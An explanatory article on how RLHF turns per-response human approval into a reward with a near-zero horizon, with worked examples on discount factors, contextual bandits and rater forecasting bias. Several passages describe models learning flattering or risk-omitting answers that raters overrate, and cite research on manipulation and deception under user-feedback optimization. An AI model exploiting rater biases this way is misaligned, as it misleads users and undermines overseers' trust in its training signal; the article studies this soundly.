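# Per-Response Human Approval as a Near-Zero-Horizon Reward for Language Models

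## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare or score responses, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher predicted scores. ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of 2022, and the developers of most leading chat assistants have used some form of it since.

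A rater usually judges a single response, sometimes a whole conversation, soon after reading it. Later events can't change the reward, even if the advice turns out badly a month later or contributes to the user gradually losing the habit of checking facts. The reward horizon is how far past an action its consequences can still change the reward credited to that action. Here it is close to zero, except that the rater's judgement may include guesses about the future. Some researchers regard this short horizon as a flaw and others as a safeguard.

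A few terms from reinforcement learning are needed to follow the argument. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, the action is the response, and the policy is the model itself. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which rewards add up; nothing after its end affects training. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

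return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 1, it adds the full 1 if the episode is still running. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns 1 for each step that the room is within two degrees of the target. A cold room takes several steps to warm, so the thermostat does well only if training credits the early switching with the later warmth.

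### From a comparison to a score

Most later work builds on the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which only continued whatever text it received. Hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model served as the starting policy.

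In the simplest version of the rating step, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having each contractor rank between four and nine responses per prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs to compare, and ranking nine yields 36.

These pairs train a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next word. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

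P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the original scores, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. A surprising choice therefore moves the scores more than an expected one.

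The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choice as scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Because the scale has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A score therefore places a response on a scale of likely approval relative to other responses, and doesn't measure how much the response benefits anyone.

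The approval is also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors who had supplied their training data, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last step, the policy receives prompts, about 31,000 of them in the InstructGPT work, and writes a response to each. The reward model scores each response without a person reading it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, so researchers call the setup a bandit problem.

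If the score were the only target, the policy would soon find odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

objective = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and β a number that the developer sets. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty about 0.3, so the change raises the reward only if it raises the score by more than 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two distributions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote that the penalty keeps the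 policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty limits how far the policy can move from π₀ to increase approval, but it does not change what approval measures, because π₀ contains no information about how a response later turned out for the user.

### The same ratings without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, introduced in May 2023, removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so a developer can put the log-ratios, scaled by β, into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly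 on the pairs. With β = 0.1, if a policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score difference is 0.14 and the predicted preference is about 53%. Training widens the gap further. Lambert stresses that the method still learns a reward model, though an implicit one. The data are the same pairs of responses, and the raters' verdicts are still the policy's only information about quality.

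In thumbs-up training, a user or tester marks a single response as good or bad instead of comparing two. An algorithm designed for such labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then makes responses like the approved ones more likely and responses like the disapproved ones less likely. A developer can also turn absolute ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Lambert describes the thumbs-up button as one of the most common ways to collect feedback from live products, though researchers have studied training on it far less than training on comparisons. The rated unit, meaning the behaviour that receives one judgement, is again a single response.

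Even in a long conversation, raters usually judge only the latest response, with the earlier turns as context. Where they judge every turn, the conversation continues from whichever response they chose, and developers then split it into separate training examples, one for each response. In both cases, a preference for a reply at turn three does not depend on how turn eight went. Developers also tend to discard the strength of a preference. Some early projects had raters mark it on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a choice of A or B before training.

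### Who gives the ratings

Three kinds of rater supply most of the judgements.

| Rater | What the rater sees | When the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Someone else's prompt, the candidate responses, written instructions | On reading, with no contact with the person who asked |
| User | Their own request and one or two responses, with full knowledge of what they wanted | During use, usually before acting on the answer |
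| AI judge | The prompt, the responses, and often a written principle or checklist | Immediately, from the text alone |

Ouyang and colleagues, who set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 40 paid contractors. The contractors had to use the prompt alone to infer what a stranger wanted, and the researchers warn that these inferences could differ from what the stranger intended. For a time the contractors also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions about the text itself, such as whether it contained violent content. This is direct evidence that raters struggled to judge the consequences of a response.

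Users who rate answers to their own prompts have the advantage of knowing what they need the answers for. But they usually rate an answer after reading it and before trying it. They may also reward a model for agreeing with them, a concern Lambert credits to a question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers.

AI judges have spread mainly because they are cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a frontier model's judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. An AI judge is consistent, even in its mistakes, and tends to favour text that resembles its own. Using an AI judge that reads only the prompt and the responses does not extend the reward's time horizon, because the judge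 has no more information about later effects than a human annotator would.

### From video clips to chat assistants, 2011 to 2022

The idea predates language models of this kind. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace it to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the version that developers later scaled up, using it to teach software agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to say which clip they preferred. Half an hour to five hours of this work was enough for most tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

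This early system differed sharply from later ones because its agent planned beyond the span that raters judged. The clips, which lasted two seconds at most, served only to fit the reward model, which predicted a reward for every step. The agent then maximized the sum of those predictions over runs that could last much longer than any clip. A robot could learn an unpromising crouch if it led to a well-rated jump several seconds later.

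Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, making each episode a single summary, the same unit that raters judged. The reward model scored only complete summaries, the episode ended when the policy produced its end-of-text marker, and the discount factor was 1. An earlier attempt at OpenAI had produced summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought poor, so the team trained its raters closely, until they agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (the researchers agreed with each other on 73%). Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

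Treating each response as a complete episode loses very little when the task is summarization. The researchers wanted summaries that convey a post faithfully to someone who has not read it, and a careful rater who has the post can check that immediately. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the same structure for almost any request a customer might type. By their measure, it worked very well. Their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred an InstructGPT model with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But one of their example prompts asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. A rater can tell whether such a list is clear, relevant and kind, but the asker learns whether it helps only months later, if at all.

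OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

### How much still rests on approval

Human approval is now one of several training signals. Lambert, whose textbook came out in print in July 2026, divides the training that follows large-scale text prediction into three kinds: imitation of good examples, the preference training described above, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third kind, a program checks the result, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or the behaviour of a piece of code, so the reward does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

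Open training recipes show the balance shifting toward checkable problems. Tülu 3, whose full details the Allen Institute for AI published in late 2024, used about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, the company ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until performance levelled off, then fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered samples, three quarters of them reasoning. It used reward models for general preferences only in a final stage, mixed with more checkable problems. Reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as much computing time as the text prediction before it, and according to Lambert, developers have kept increasing the compute they use for this phase, chiefly in checkable domains.

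The role of human approval is harder to determine in the training recipes of 2026. Xiaomi, Nvidia, DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K3 first train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4). They then train one final model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text that the final model writes itself. The training signal in this last stage comes from the specialists, so any human approval used to train them affects the final model indirectly. Lambert's account of these recipes gives no figure for how much approval contributes.

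Agent training can lengthen the horizon within a task. A coding agent calls tools, reads the results and continues, so its episode can contain many steps, and a reward at the end can credit an early decision for a later success. The effects on the person who commissioned the work still fall outside the episode unless someone measures them and feeds them back into training. For tasks with no checkable answer, developers increasingly have an AI judge score responses against a checklist written for each prompt, which still measures approval but divides it into smaller questions.

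"Preference data" may no longer reflect a preference that anyone expressed. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the "chosen" responses from a large Qwen model and the "rejected" ones from a very small Qwen model. They ranked the responses by which model wrote them, without judging each pair.

Lambert reports, however, that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. It is unclear how much of those companies' training this data accounts for. He writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and that ChatGPT and Claude by 2026 go through many rounds of it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described Constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies preference data by comparing responses against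 written principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which states how it wants its models to behave, but outsiders do not know how it translates into instructions for raters. It is also generally unclear whether a company trains on the choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings it collects from users or only uses them to compare models. Lambert's book is a secondary account that relies most on open models, so developers may have disclosed details that it omits. He also credits preference training with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect from an assistant. Even full disclosure of prompt counts or computing hours would not settle how much approval matters to a user, because a fairly small stage of training can set that manner for every conversation.

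## Why a rated response makes a contextual bandit

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each action in each state, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

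*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses phone apps that decide during the day whether to send someone a health prompt. The state might include the person's heart rate and reported stress, the action is to send the prompt or hold it back, and the reward reflects how the person responds. A badly judged prompt can lead the person to delete the app, which ends every later chance to help. An MDP can represent that risk because its actions can change the next state.

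A contextual bandit leaves this effect out. The learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. Then a new context arrives that has nothing to do with what the learner just did. (The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and researchers still call the available actions "arms".) In symbols, with s for the state or context and a for the action:

MDP: next state ~ P(s′ given s, a)

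Contextual bandit: next context ~ ν, whatever s and a were

Here ν is a fixed distribution. Gazi and colleagues define the contextual bandit as an MDP that lasts a single step, and their causal diagrams of the two differ only in the arrow from the action to the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the examples of a system that chooses an advertisement to suit a web page and a doctor who chooses a treatment to suit a patient. The medical example fits if each patient is new. If the same patient comes back every month, today's treatment affects the condition the doctor sees next, and the problem becomes an MDP with more than one step.

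For a language model in approval training, the prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and the reward model's score is the reward. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response, so there are no state transitions. Lambert lists this among the main departures from ordinary reinforcement learning. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states the general assumption that one fixed process generates the contexts and another fixed process generates the rewards.

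Outside training, the assumption that a response does not affect later prompts is false. A response influences the user's next question, and a year of responses may influence what the user can do alone. The contextual bandit describes the training procedure accurately but omits most of the effects on the user.

The raters' data come from a slightly different problem, which Kaufmann and colleagues call a dueling bandit because the rater sees at least two responses to one prompt and reports only which is better. They think the main appeal of the bandit description is that a learner with no environment to explore can use simpler methods, such as direct preference optimization.

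The approach also has a precedent in machine translation. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that earlier researchers who used user feedback to improve translation systems treated each translated sentence as one action. Translation fits the bandit description well because the quality of one translated sentence rarely affects which sentence the user needs translated next.

### The same response, token by token

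Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so many researchers describe writing a single response as an MDP with hundreds of steps. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the full description. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, with no randomness. Every token earns a reward of zero until the model produces its end-of-sequence token, which earns the score for the whole response. The process then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and every later reward is zero.

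With γ = 1, the return is

0 + 0 + … + R(x, y) + 0 + 0 + … = R(x, y)

where R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The sum formally runs forever, which may suggest a long horizon, but only one term differs from zero. Han and Hu show that the average return is the same whether one treats the response as a single action or as a series of tokens. Their result requires that every response eventually ends, and developers ensure this by capping the length.

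| | Response as one action | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | The complete response | The next token |
| Transition | None | Append the token |
| Reward | The response's score | Zero, then the response's score at the last token |
| Discount factor | No role with a single step | 1 |
| End | When the response is complete | When the response is complete |

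Both descriptions therefore end when the last word of the answer appears, which may be before the user has finished reading. Dividing the answer into 500 steps adds decisions only before that point.

Although the problem has a very short horizon, it uses the largest possible discount factor, γ = 1, which Lambert explains helps the algorithm treat all the tokens as parts of one action. With γ = 0.999 per token, an 800-token answer with a score of 0.9 would have a discounted value of about 0.40 at the first token, while a 200-token answer with a score of 0.6 would have a value of about 0.49, so training would favour the worse answer because it is shorter. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) presents a method that avoids this problem in tasks with several turns by applying the discount only between the last token of one turn and the first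 token of the next. The paper notes that discounting within a turn makes the best choice of tokens inconsistent with the best choice of whole actions.

Researchers disagree about how much the token-level description adds. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that it reduces to a contextual bandit. Each state is a record of the actions so far, the transitions are deterministic, and the only reward arrives at the end, so writing a whole response amounts to pulling a single arm. They study training on problems with checkable answers, which shows that the bandit structure does not depend on human approval. They also point out that a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization, gives every token in a response equal credit. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, they roughly matched its performance with a simpler procedure that samples answers, checks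 them and fine-tunes the model on the results.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give individual tokens a larger role. They observe that standard RLHF learns its reward as if for a bandit but optimizes the policy token by token, which they call a contradiction. Direct preference optimization was originally derived purely as a bandit method, and they derive it again at the token level. They conclude that a model trained this way learns an implicit reward for each token and can assign some credit to particular parts of a response. The argument of Samineni and colleagues is strongest for algorithms that spread credit evenly across tokens and weaker for methods that estimate how much each token contributed.

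The credit allows planning within a response. A model may open an explanation with a dry definition that wins no approval by itself, because it makes the rest clearer and raises the final score. Researchers have tried to make such planning easier to learn. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the single score with rewards for individual tokens. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that divides the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how heavily that model drew on each token. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy also applies at every token, so in practice the intermediate rewards are not exactly zero.

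None of these refinements changes when the episode ends. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues defines the value of the final state, meaning all the reward still to come, as zero. Finer credit assignment can help a model identify the sentence that won the rater's approval, but not how that sentence affected the user a month later.

### An invented example: help with an essay

The numbers in this example are invented. A student asks an assistant for help with an essay. If the assistant writes the essay, raters score the response 0.9, and the student's later writing skill falls by 0.5. If it guides the student through an outline and a first paragraph, raters score the response 0.7, and the student's later writing skill rises by 0.4.

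Writing the essay scores 0.9 and the alternative scores 0.7, so training favours writing the essay. The size of the effect depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the essay over the alternative by e², or about 7.4. If the two responses were equally likely at the start and were the only ones available, the trained assistant would write the essay about 88% of the time.

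Now suppose that someone tests the student's skill 60 days later and that training adds the result to the return, with γ applied once a day:

writing = 0.9 − 0.5·γ⁶⁰

guiding = 0.7 + 0.4·γ⁶⁰

Guiding has the higher return when 0.9·γ⁶⁰ is greater than 0.2, which requires γ to exceed about 0.975. The last column of the table gives the returns in ordinary approval training, where there is no skill score.

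| Daily γ | Weight on day 60 | Writing, with skill scored | Guiding, with skill scored | Ordinary training: writing / guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
| 0.975 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.9 / 0.7 |

The last column never changes because the only reward arrives at step zero, where its weight is γ⁰ = 1. A developer who raised γ from 0.95 to 1 to make the tutor more far-sighted would therefore get the same tutor.

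The threshold also shows that a discount reduces the weight of later effects gradually. Gazi and colleagues explain γ as the probability that the process continues for another step, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With a daily γ of 0.975, the effective horizon is 40 days, but a large effect on day 60 still decides the outcome because it keeps 22% of its weight.

If a skill score were added, someone would still have to choose the exchange rate between skill and approval, since the example puts both on one scale. If a point of skill is worth only half a point of approval, the threshold for γ rises to about 0.987. With a single delayed outcome, a low exchange rate has the same effect on the comparison as a low γ, so a developer can neglect the student's learning by setting either one too low.

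### Three causes of a missing later effect

People often call a system "short-sighted" without saying why later effects don't influence it. Any of three causes could give the essay-writing response the higher return, and each has its own remedy.

A low discount factor is one cause. The test on day 60 takes place and its result counts toward the return, but with too little weight. With γ = 0.95, the skill scores change each of the two returns by only about 0.02, and writing still has the higher return. Raising γ fixes this.

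Ending an episode early has the same effect at any γ. Suppose the school does test the student and records the result, but the training episode ends with the assistant's response. Nothing then connects the result to the response that helped cause it. To connect them, the developer would have to extend the episode to include the test or add the result to the response's reward when it arrives.

The remaining cause is that nobody records the outcome. Extending the episode to 60 days would then add no data. If the developer entered zero for the missing skill score, both responses would receive the same zero, and their totals would stay at 0.9 and 0.7. Only a new measurement or a credible estimate of the skill score could change the result.

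Ordinary approval training ends the episode early and keeps no record of what follows, while the discount factor γ is at its maximum of 1. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) derive the bandit from this discount factor and the fact that the model takes no further actions for the given prompt. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write preference training as an MDP with a horizon of one step and γ = 1. For agents that use tools over many steps, they give a horizon longer than one step, even though γ is lower, at less than 1.

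The return in approval training contains no later rewards to discount, so it is a mistake to say that approval training discounts the future heavily.

The length of the rated unit doesn't determine the horizon either. Christiano and colleagues trained robots to plan over runs much longer than the clips that raters judged. Chat training has a short horizon both because the rater judges a single response and because the episode ends with that response.

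### Conversation history and later turns

The conversation an assistant reads before it replies is part of the state, so the conversation can be very long while the training horizon is short. The horizon determines which later events can raise or lower the reward for the current reply.

Suppose the student and the assistant each send eight messages, and the developer splits the conversation into one training example per response, as is usual. The prompt in the example for turn eight contains the seven earlier exchanges, including any misleading reply the assistant gave at turn three. These exchanges may well affect which reply a rater likes best, but the reward applies only to the reply at turn eight.

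Splitting the conversation also removes the user's reactions to the current policy's replies. The training example for turn four contains what the assistant said at turn three when the data were collected. The current policy might say something quite different at turn three, but training never produces the user's response to it. An eight-turn conversation becomes eight contextual bandit problems, some with very long contexts.

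Training over several turns changes this. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes an episode as N turns, each with a query from the environment and a response from the model. N = 1 is the single-turn case, however much transcript the query contains. With N = 8 and rewards summed over all turns, the reply at turn three can earn credit for what happens at turn eight, and the user's messages become transitions that the assistant influences. *Agent-R1* (2025) similarly notes that the state in single-turn training is normally just the current text, which is enough until the model must interact with an environment over several rounds. Its multi-turn framework records the environment's feedback at each step and allows rewards both along the way and at the end.

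There is some evidence that counting later turns improves results. The entropy-regularized method described earlier, which trains a model to write code, look at what went wrong and revise, outperformed a one-step variant. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because the one-step variant also couldn't correct its mistakes.

Memory across conversations can make the distinction harder to see. If an assistant keeps notes about its users, a student might tell it in March that she failed an exam because it had written all her essays since January. The consequence is now in the context, where it may change the March reply, and a rater may reward the assistant for responding with care. But the January replies keep their original scores, so the failed exam does not lead training to make such replies less likely. Rewarding whole conversations would not change this, since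 each January conversation ended long before the exam.

### Why the horizon is near zero

During policy training, the reward R(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the response y. If two users asked the same question and got the same answer, the score would be the same even if one flourished and the other came to harm. The horizon at this stage is therefore exactly zero beyond the end of the response.

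The horizon is near zero rather than exactly zero because some time passes between a response and its rating. A contractor may check a fact or run a piece of code before rating, and a mistake that surfaces in those minutes can lower the rating. A user occasionally tries the advice and then returns to click thumbs-down. That rating reflects a consequence of the advice, and if the developer trains on it, the horizon for that response extends to the moment of the click.

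Ratings can also include the rater's guess about later consequences. If the raters in the essay example took 0.25 off the finished essay because they expected it to harm the student's learning, its score would fall to 0.65 and guiding the student would score higher, with no change to γ or the length of the episode. But the deduction would be the same whether the student studied the finished essay closely and learned from it or handed it in unread.

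Later effects could also influence a model outside the reward. Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in practice as a cycle in which people deploy a system, analyse the data and deploy a revised version. An assistant that had made its users more dependent would probably receive different prompts in the next cycle, so the bandit's assumption of a fixed source of contexts holds, at best, within one round of training. The new prompts would change what the next model learns from, but they would not add to the reward of the earlier responses. Developers may also choose between finished versions based on later behaviour, such as whether users come back the following month. That choice could favour a version because of its delayed effects, even though every response in its training had a reward horizon close to zero.

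## What raters can judge about the future

A reward for a single response can still reflect long-term effects if the rater anticipates them. If every rater in the essay example forecast the effect on the student's writing exactly, the scores would equal the returns with γ = 1, and training would favour guiding the student. Such a rater supplies an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest long-run value does not need to plan. Some researchers favour this arrangement for safety because people, rather than the model, predict the long-term effects.

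This objection to calling approval short-sighted is valid, but its strength depends on how good the raters' forecasts are.

### Quality, forecast and error

A rating has two parts:

rating = present quality + rater's forecast

Present quality covers what the rater can check on reading, such as clarity, relevance and accuracy. The forecast is whatever the rater adds or takes off for expected consequences, and it has parts of its own:

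forecast = true later value + random error + bias

The random error in a rater's forecast differs from rater to rater and averages zero. The bias is error caused by the response, and it pushes raters in the same direction. A response can bias the forecast because it supplies much of the evidence. Raters take in its arguments, tone and choice of facts just before guessing how things will turn out.

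Suppose a nurse asks whether she should leave her job to open a café. One answer praises her courage and sets out a vivid plan for the first year, with nothing about how much money she could lose. The other suggests that she work weekends in a café first and save six months of living costs. These figures are invented, on a ten-point scale:

| | Encouraging answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
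| Present quality | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| True later value | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Bias | +3.0 | 0 |
| Average forecast | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Average rating | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Present quality plus true later value | 4.0 | 6.5 |

On average, the raters expect each answer to help her by one point, so the one with livelier writing wins. If their forecasts had been correct, the cautious answer would have won by 2.5 points.

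Adding raters makes the panel more likely to make the wrong choice. Suppose each rater's random error on each answer is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single rater then prefers the encouraging answer 57% of the time, the average of 25 raters favours it 81% of the time, and the average of 100 raters favours it 96% of the time. Without the bias, a single rater would prefer the encouraging answer 19% of the time, and a panel of 25 almost never would.

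A reward model fitted to many raters' choices roughly averages their judgments, so their individual errors largely cancel while the errors they share remain in the score. A shared error affects training only if it differs between the responses being compared. If raters are too optimistic about cafés in general, for example, they overrate both answers by the same amount, and the comparison doesn't change.

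Policy training then pushes the score up across far more answers than raters ever compared. Suppose the possible answers to one question vary in true worth (present quality plus true later value) and, independently, in bias, both along bell curves. Among answers with a given above-average score, bias accounts on average for this share of the excess:

share due to bias = variance of bias / (variance of bias + variance of true worth)

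The share is 20% if the standard deviation of the bias is half that of true worth, and 50% if the two are equal. True worth still rises in both cases, so a biased forecast does not by itself make training harmful. Training does harm when the features that mislead raters also make an answer worse, as leaving out the risks does in the nurse's case.

If the ratings are used directly as scores and β = 1, ratings based on correct forecasts would multiply the odds of the cautious answer over the encouraging one by e^2.5, or about 12. The biased ratings instead multiply the odds of the encouraging answer by e^0.5, or about 1.6. This happens even if the policy has learned nothing about raters, because training makes higher-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored higher.

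### Where forecasts hold up and where they fail

A rater's forecast is most trustworthy when the rater has seen how many similar cases turned out. A pharmacist rating an answer about combining two common medicines already knows what the combination usually does, so a confident tone will have little effect on their judgment. This kind of expertise reduces the random error, and it also reduces the bias because the rater relies less on the response for evidence. Experience helps less without feedback. A careers adviser, for example, may see hundreds of clients leave for new jobs and never learn how they fared.

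Developers consult experts on consequences that ordinary raters would find hard to judge. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI used guidance from mental health experts in an October 2025 update to train GPT-5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to recognize distress and point people to crisis services. The notes don't include figures on how those people fared later.

Missing facts about the user are harder to overcome. If the nurse has two years' savings and once ran a restaurant, the encouraging answer may be the better one, but every member of the panel reads the same prompt and none of them can know whether this is true. At best they can forecast for the typical person who might have written it. The assistant has much the same problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the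 answer.

Users know their own savings, but they are also the ones being flattered when an answer is flattering. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, whereas a user's messages can reveal weaknesses specific to that user.

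Almost no rater can forecast an effect that builds up over many conversations. Suppose each ready-made answer weakens a user's habit of checking facts by 0.01 points on the scale above. After 300 answers the loss is 3 points, as large as the bias in the café example, but a rater sees only one answer and a loss of 0.01. With the same random errors as before, it would take about 80,000 comparisons just to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.01. Even this assumes that raters forecast such a small loss at all. The effect of one answer also depends on later answers, which a different version of the assistant may write. Showing raters a simulation of the consequences would replace some guessing with evidence, but only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

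### Written principles as recorded foresight

A developer who studies thousands of conversations may notice a model's habit that slowly harms people and write a rule against it. A human or AI judge can then apply the rule to one response without forecasting anything. The developer has already made the forecast, with more evidence than a rater of a single message has, and the response can't have biased it because the developer hadn't seen it. A persuasive response can still mislead the judge about whether the rule applies. If the rule is wrong, the same mistake affects every score that depends on it.

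OpenAI's Model Spec contains several rules of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version aims to help users make their own best decisions, partly by working out their goals and offering critical feedback. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which it describes as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

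A month later, OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties", a section against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The section has root authority, the highest level, so neither developers nor users can override it. The latest revision, in August 2026, mainly clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

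OpenAI's rule on real-world ties addresses delayed outcomes through features a judge can look for in the response itself, such as wording that invites dependence. It does not require the model to predict how a user's life will go. OpenAI also describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. A rule for the typical case will sometimes be wrong for a particular person, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that its defaults will not work for all users and contexts.

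Anthropic addresses the long run more openly. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts users' reliance on Claude when they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard is sensible, but anyone judging a response by it still has to do part of the forecasting, by guessing what the user would endorse later.

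A principle can bring foresight into training only if the judge applies it correctly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides some evidence. It describes a test that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts, each a short conversation, for 225 clauses of the document. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, and scores the response from 1 to 7. The researchers take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

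Guo and Wolfe also checked the judge. They wrote hypothetical responses to each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, compared these labels with the judge's verdicts, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. This is a reasonable way to find errors, though their post gives no rate of agreement. They found that the case-by-case notes made the judge more accurate, even though the Model Spec alone should in principle be enough. So at least some of the foresight in these verdicts comes from someone who thought about the particular case beforehand. The judge was also the model with the best score, and that score should be treated with some caution because AI judges are biased towards text like their own.

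The test provides little evidence about long-term effects. It has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe say that these represent simple, everyday situations. They report results by section of the Model Spec and give no separate figure for users' long-term interests. A short conversation can show whether a judge objects to a clingy sentence, but not whether it would notice dependence that grows over a hundred exchanges that each look harmless. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that developers should publish results for each behaviour in their specifications and keep reporting after release. Those reports would at least show how the rules on reliance perform in use.

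### What a model learned from simulated users

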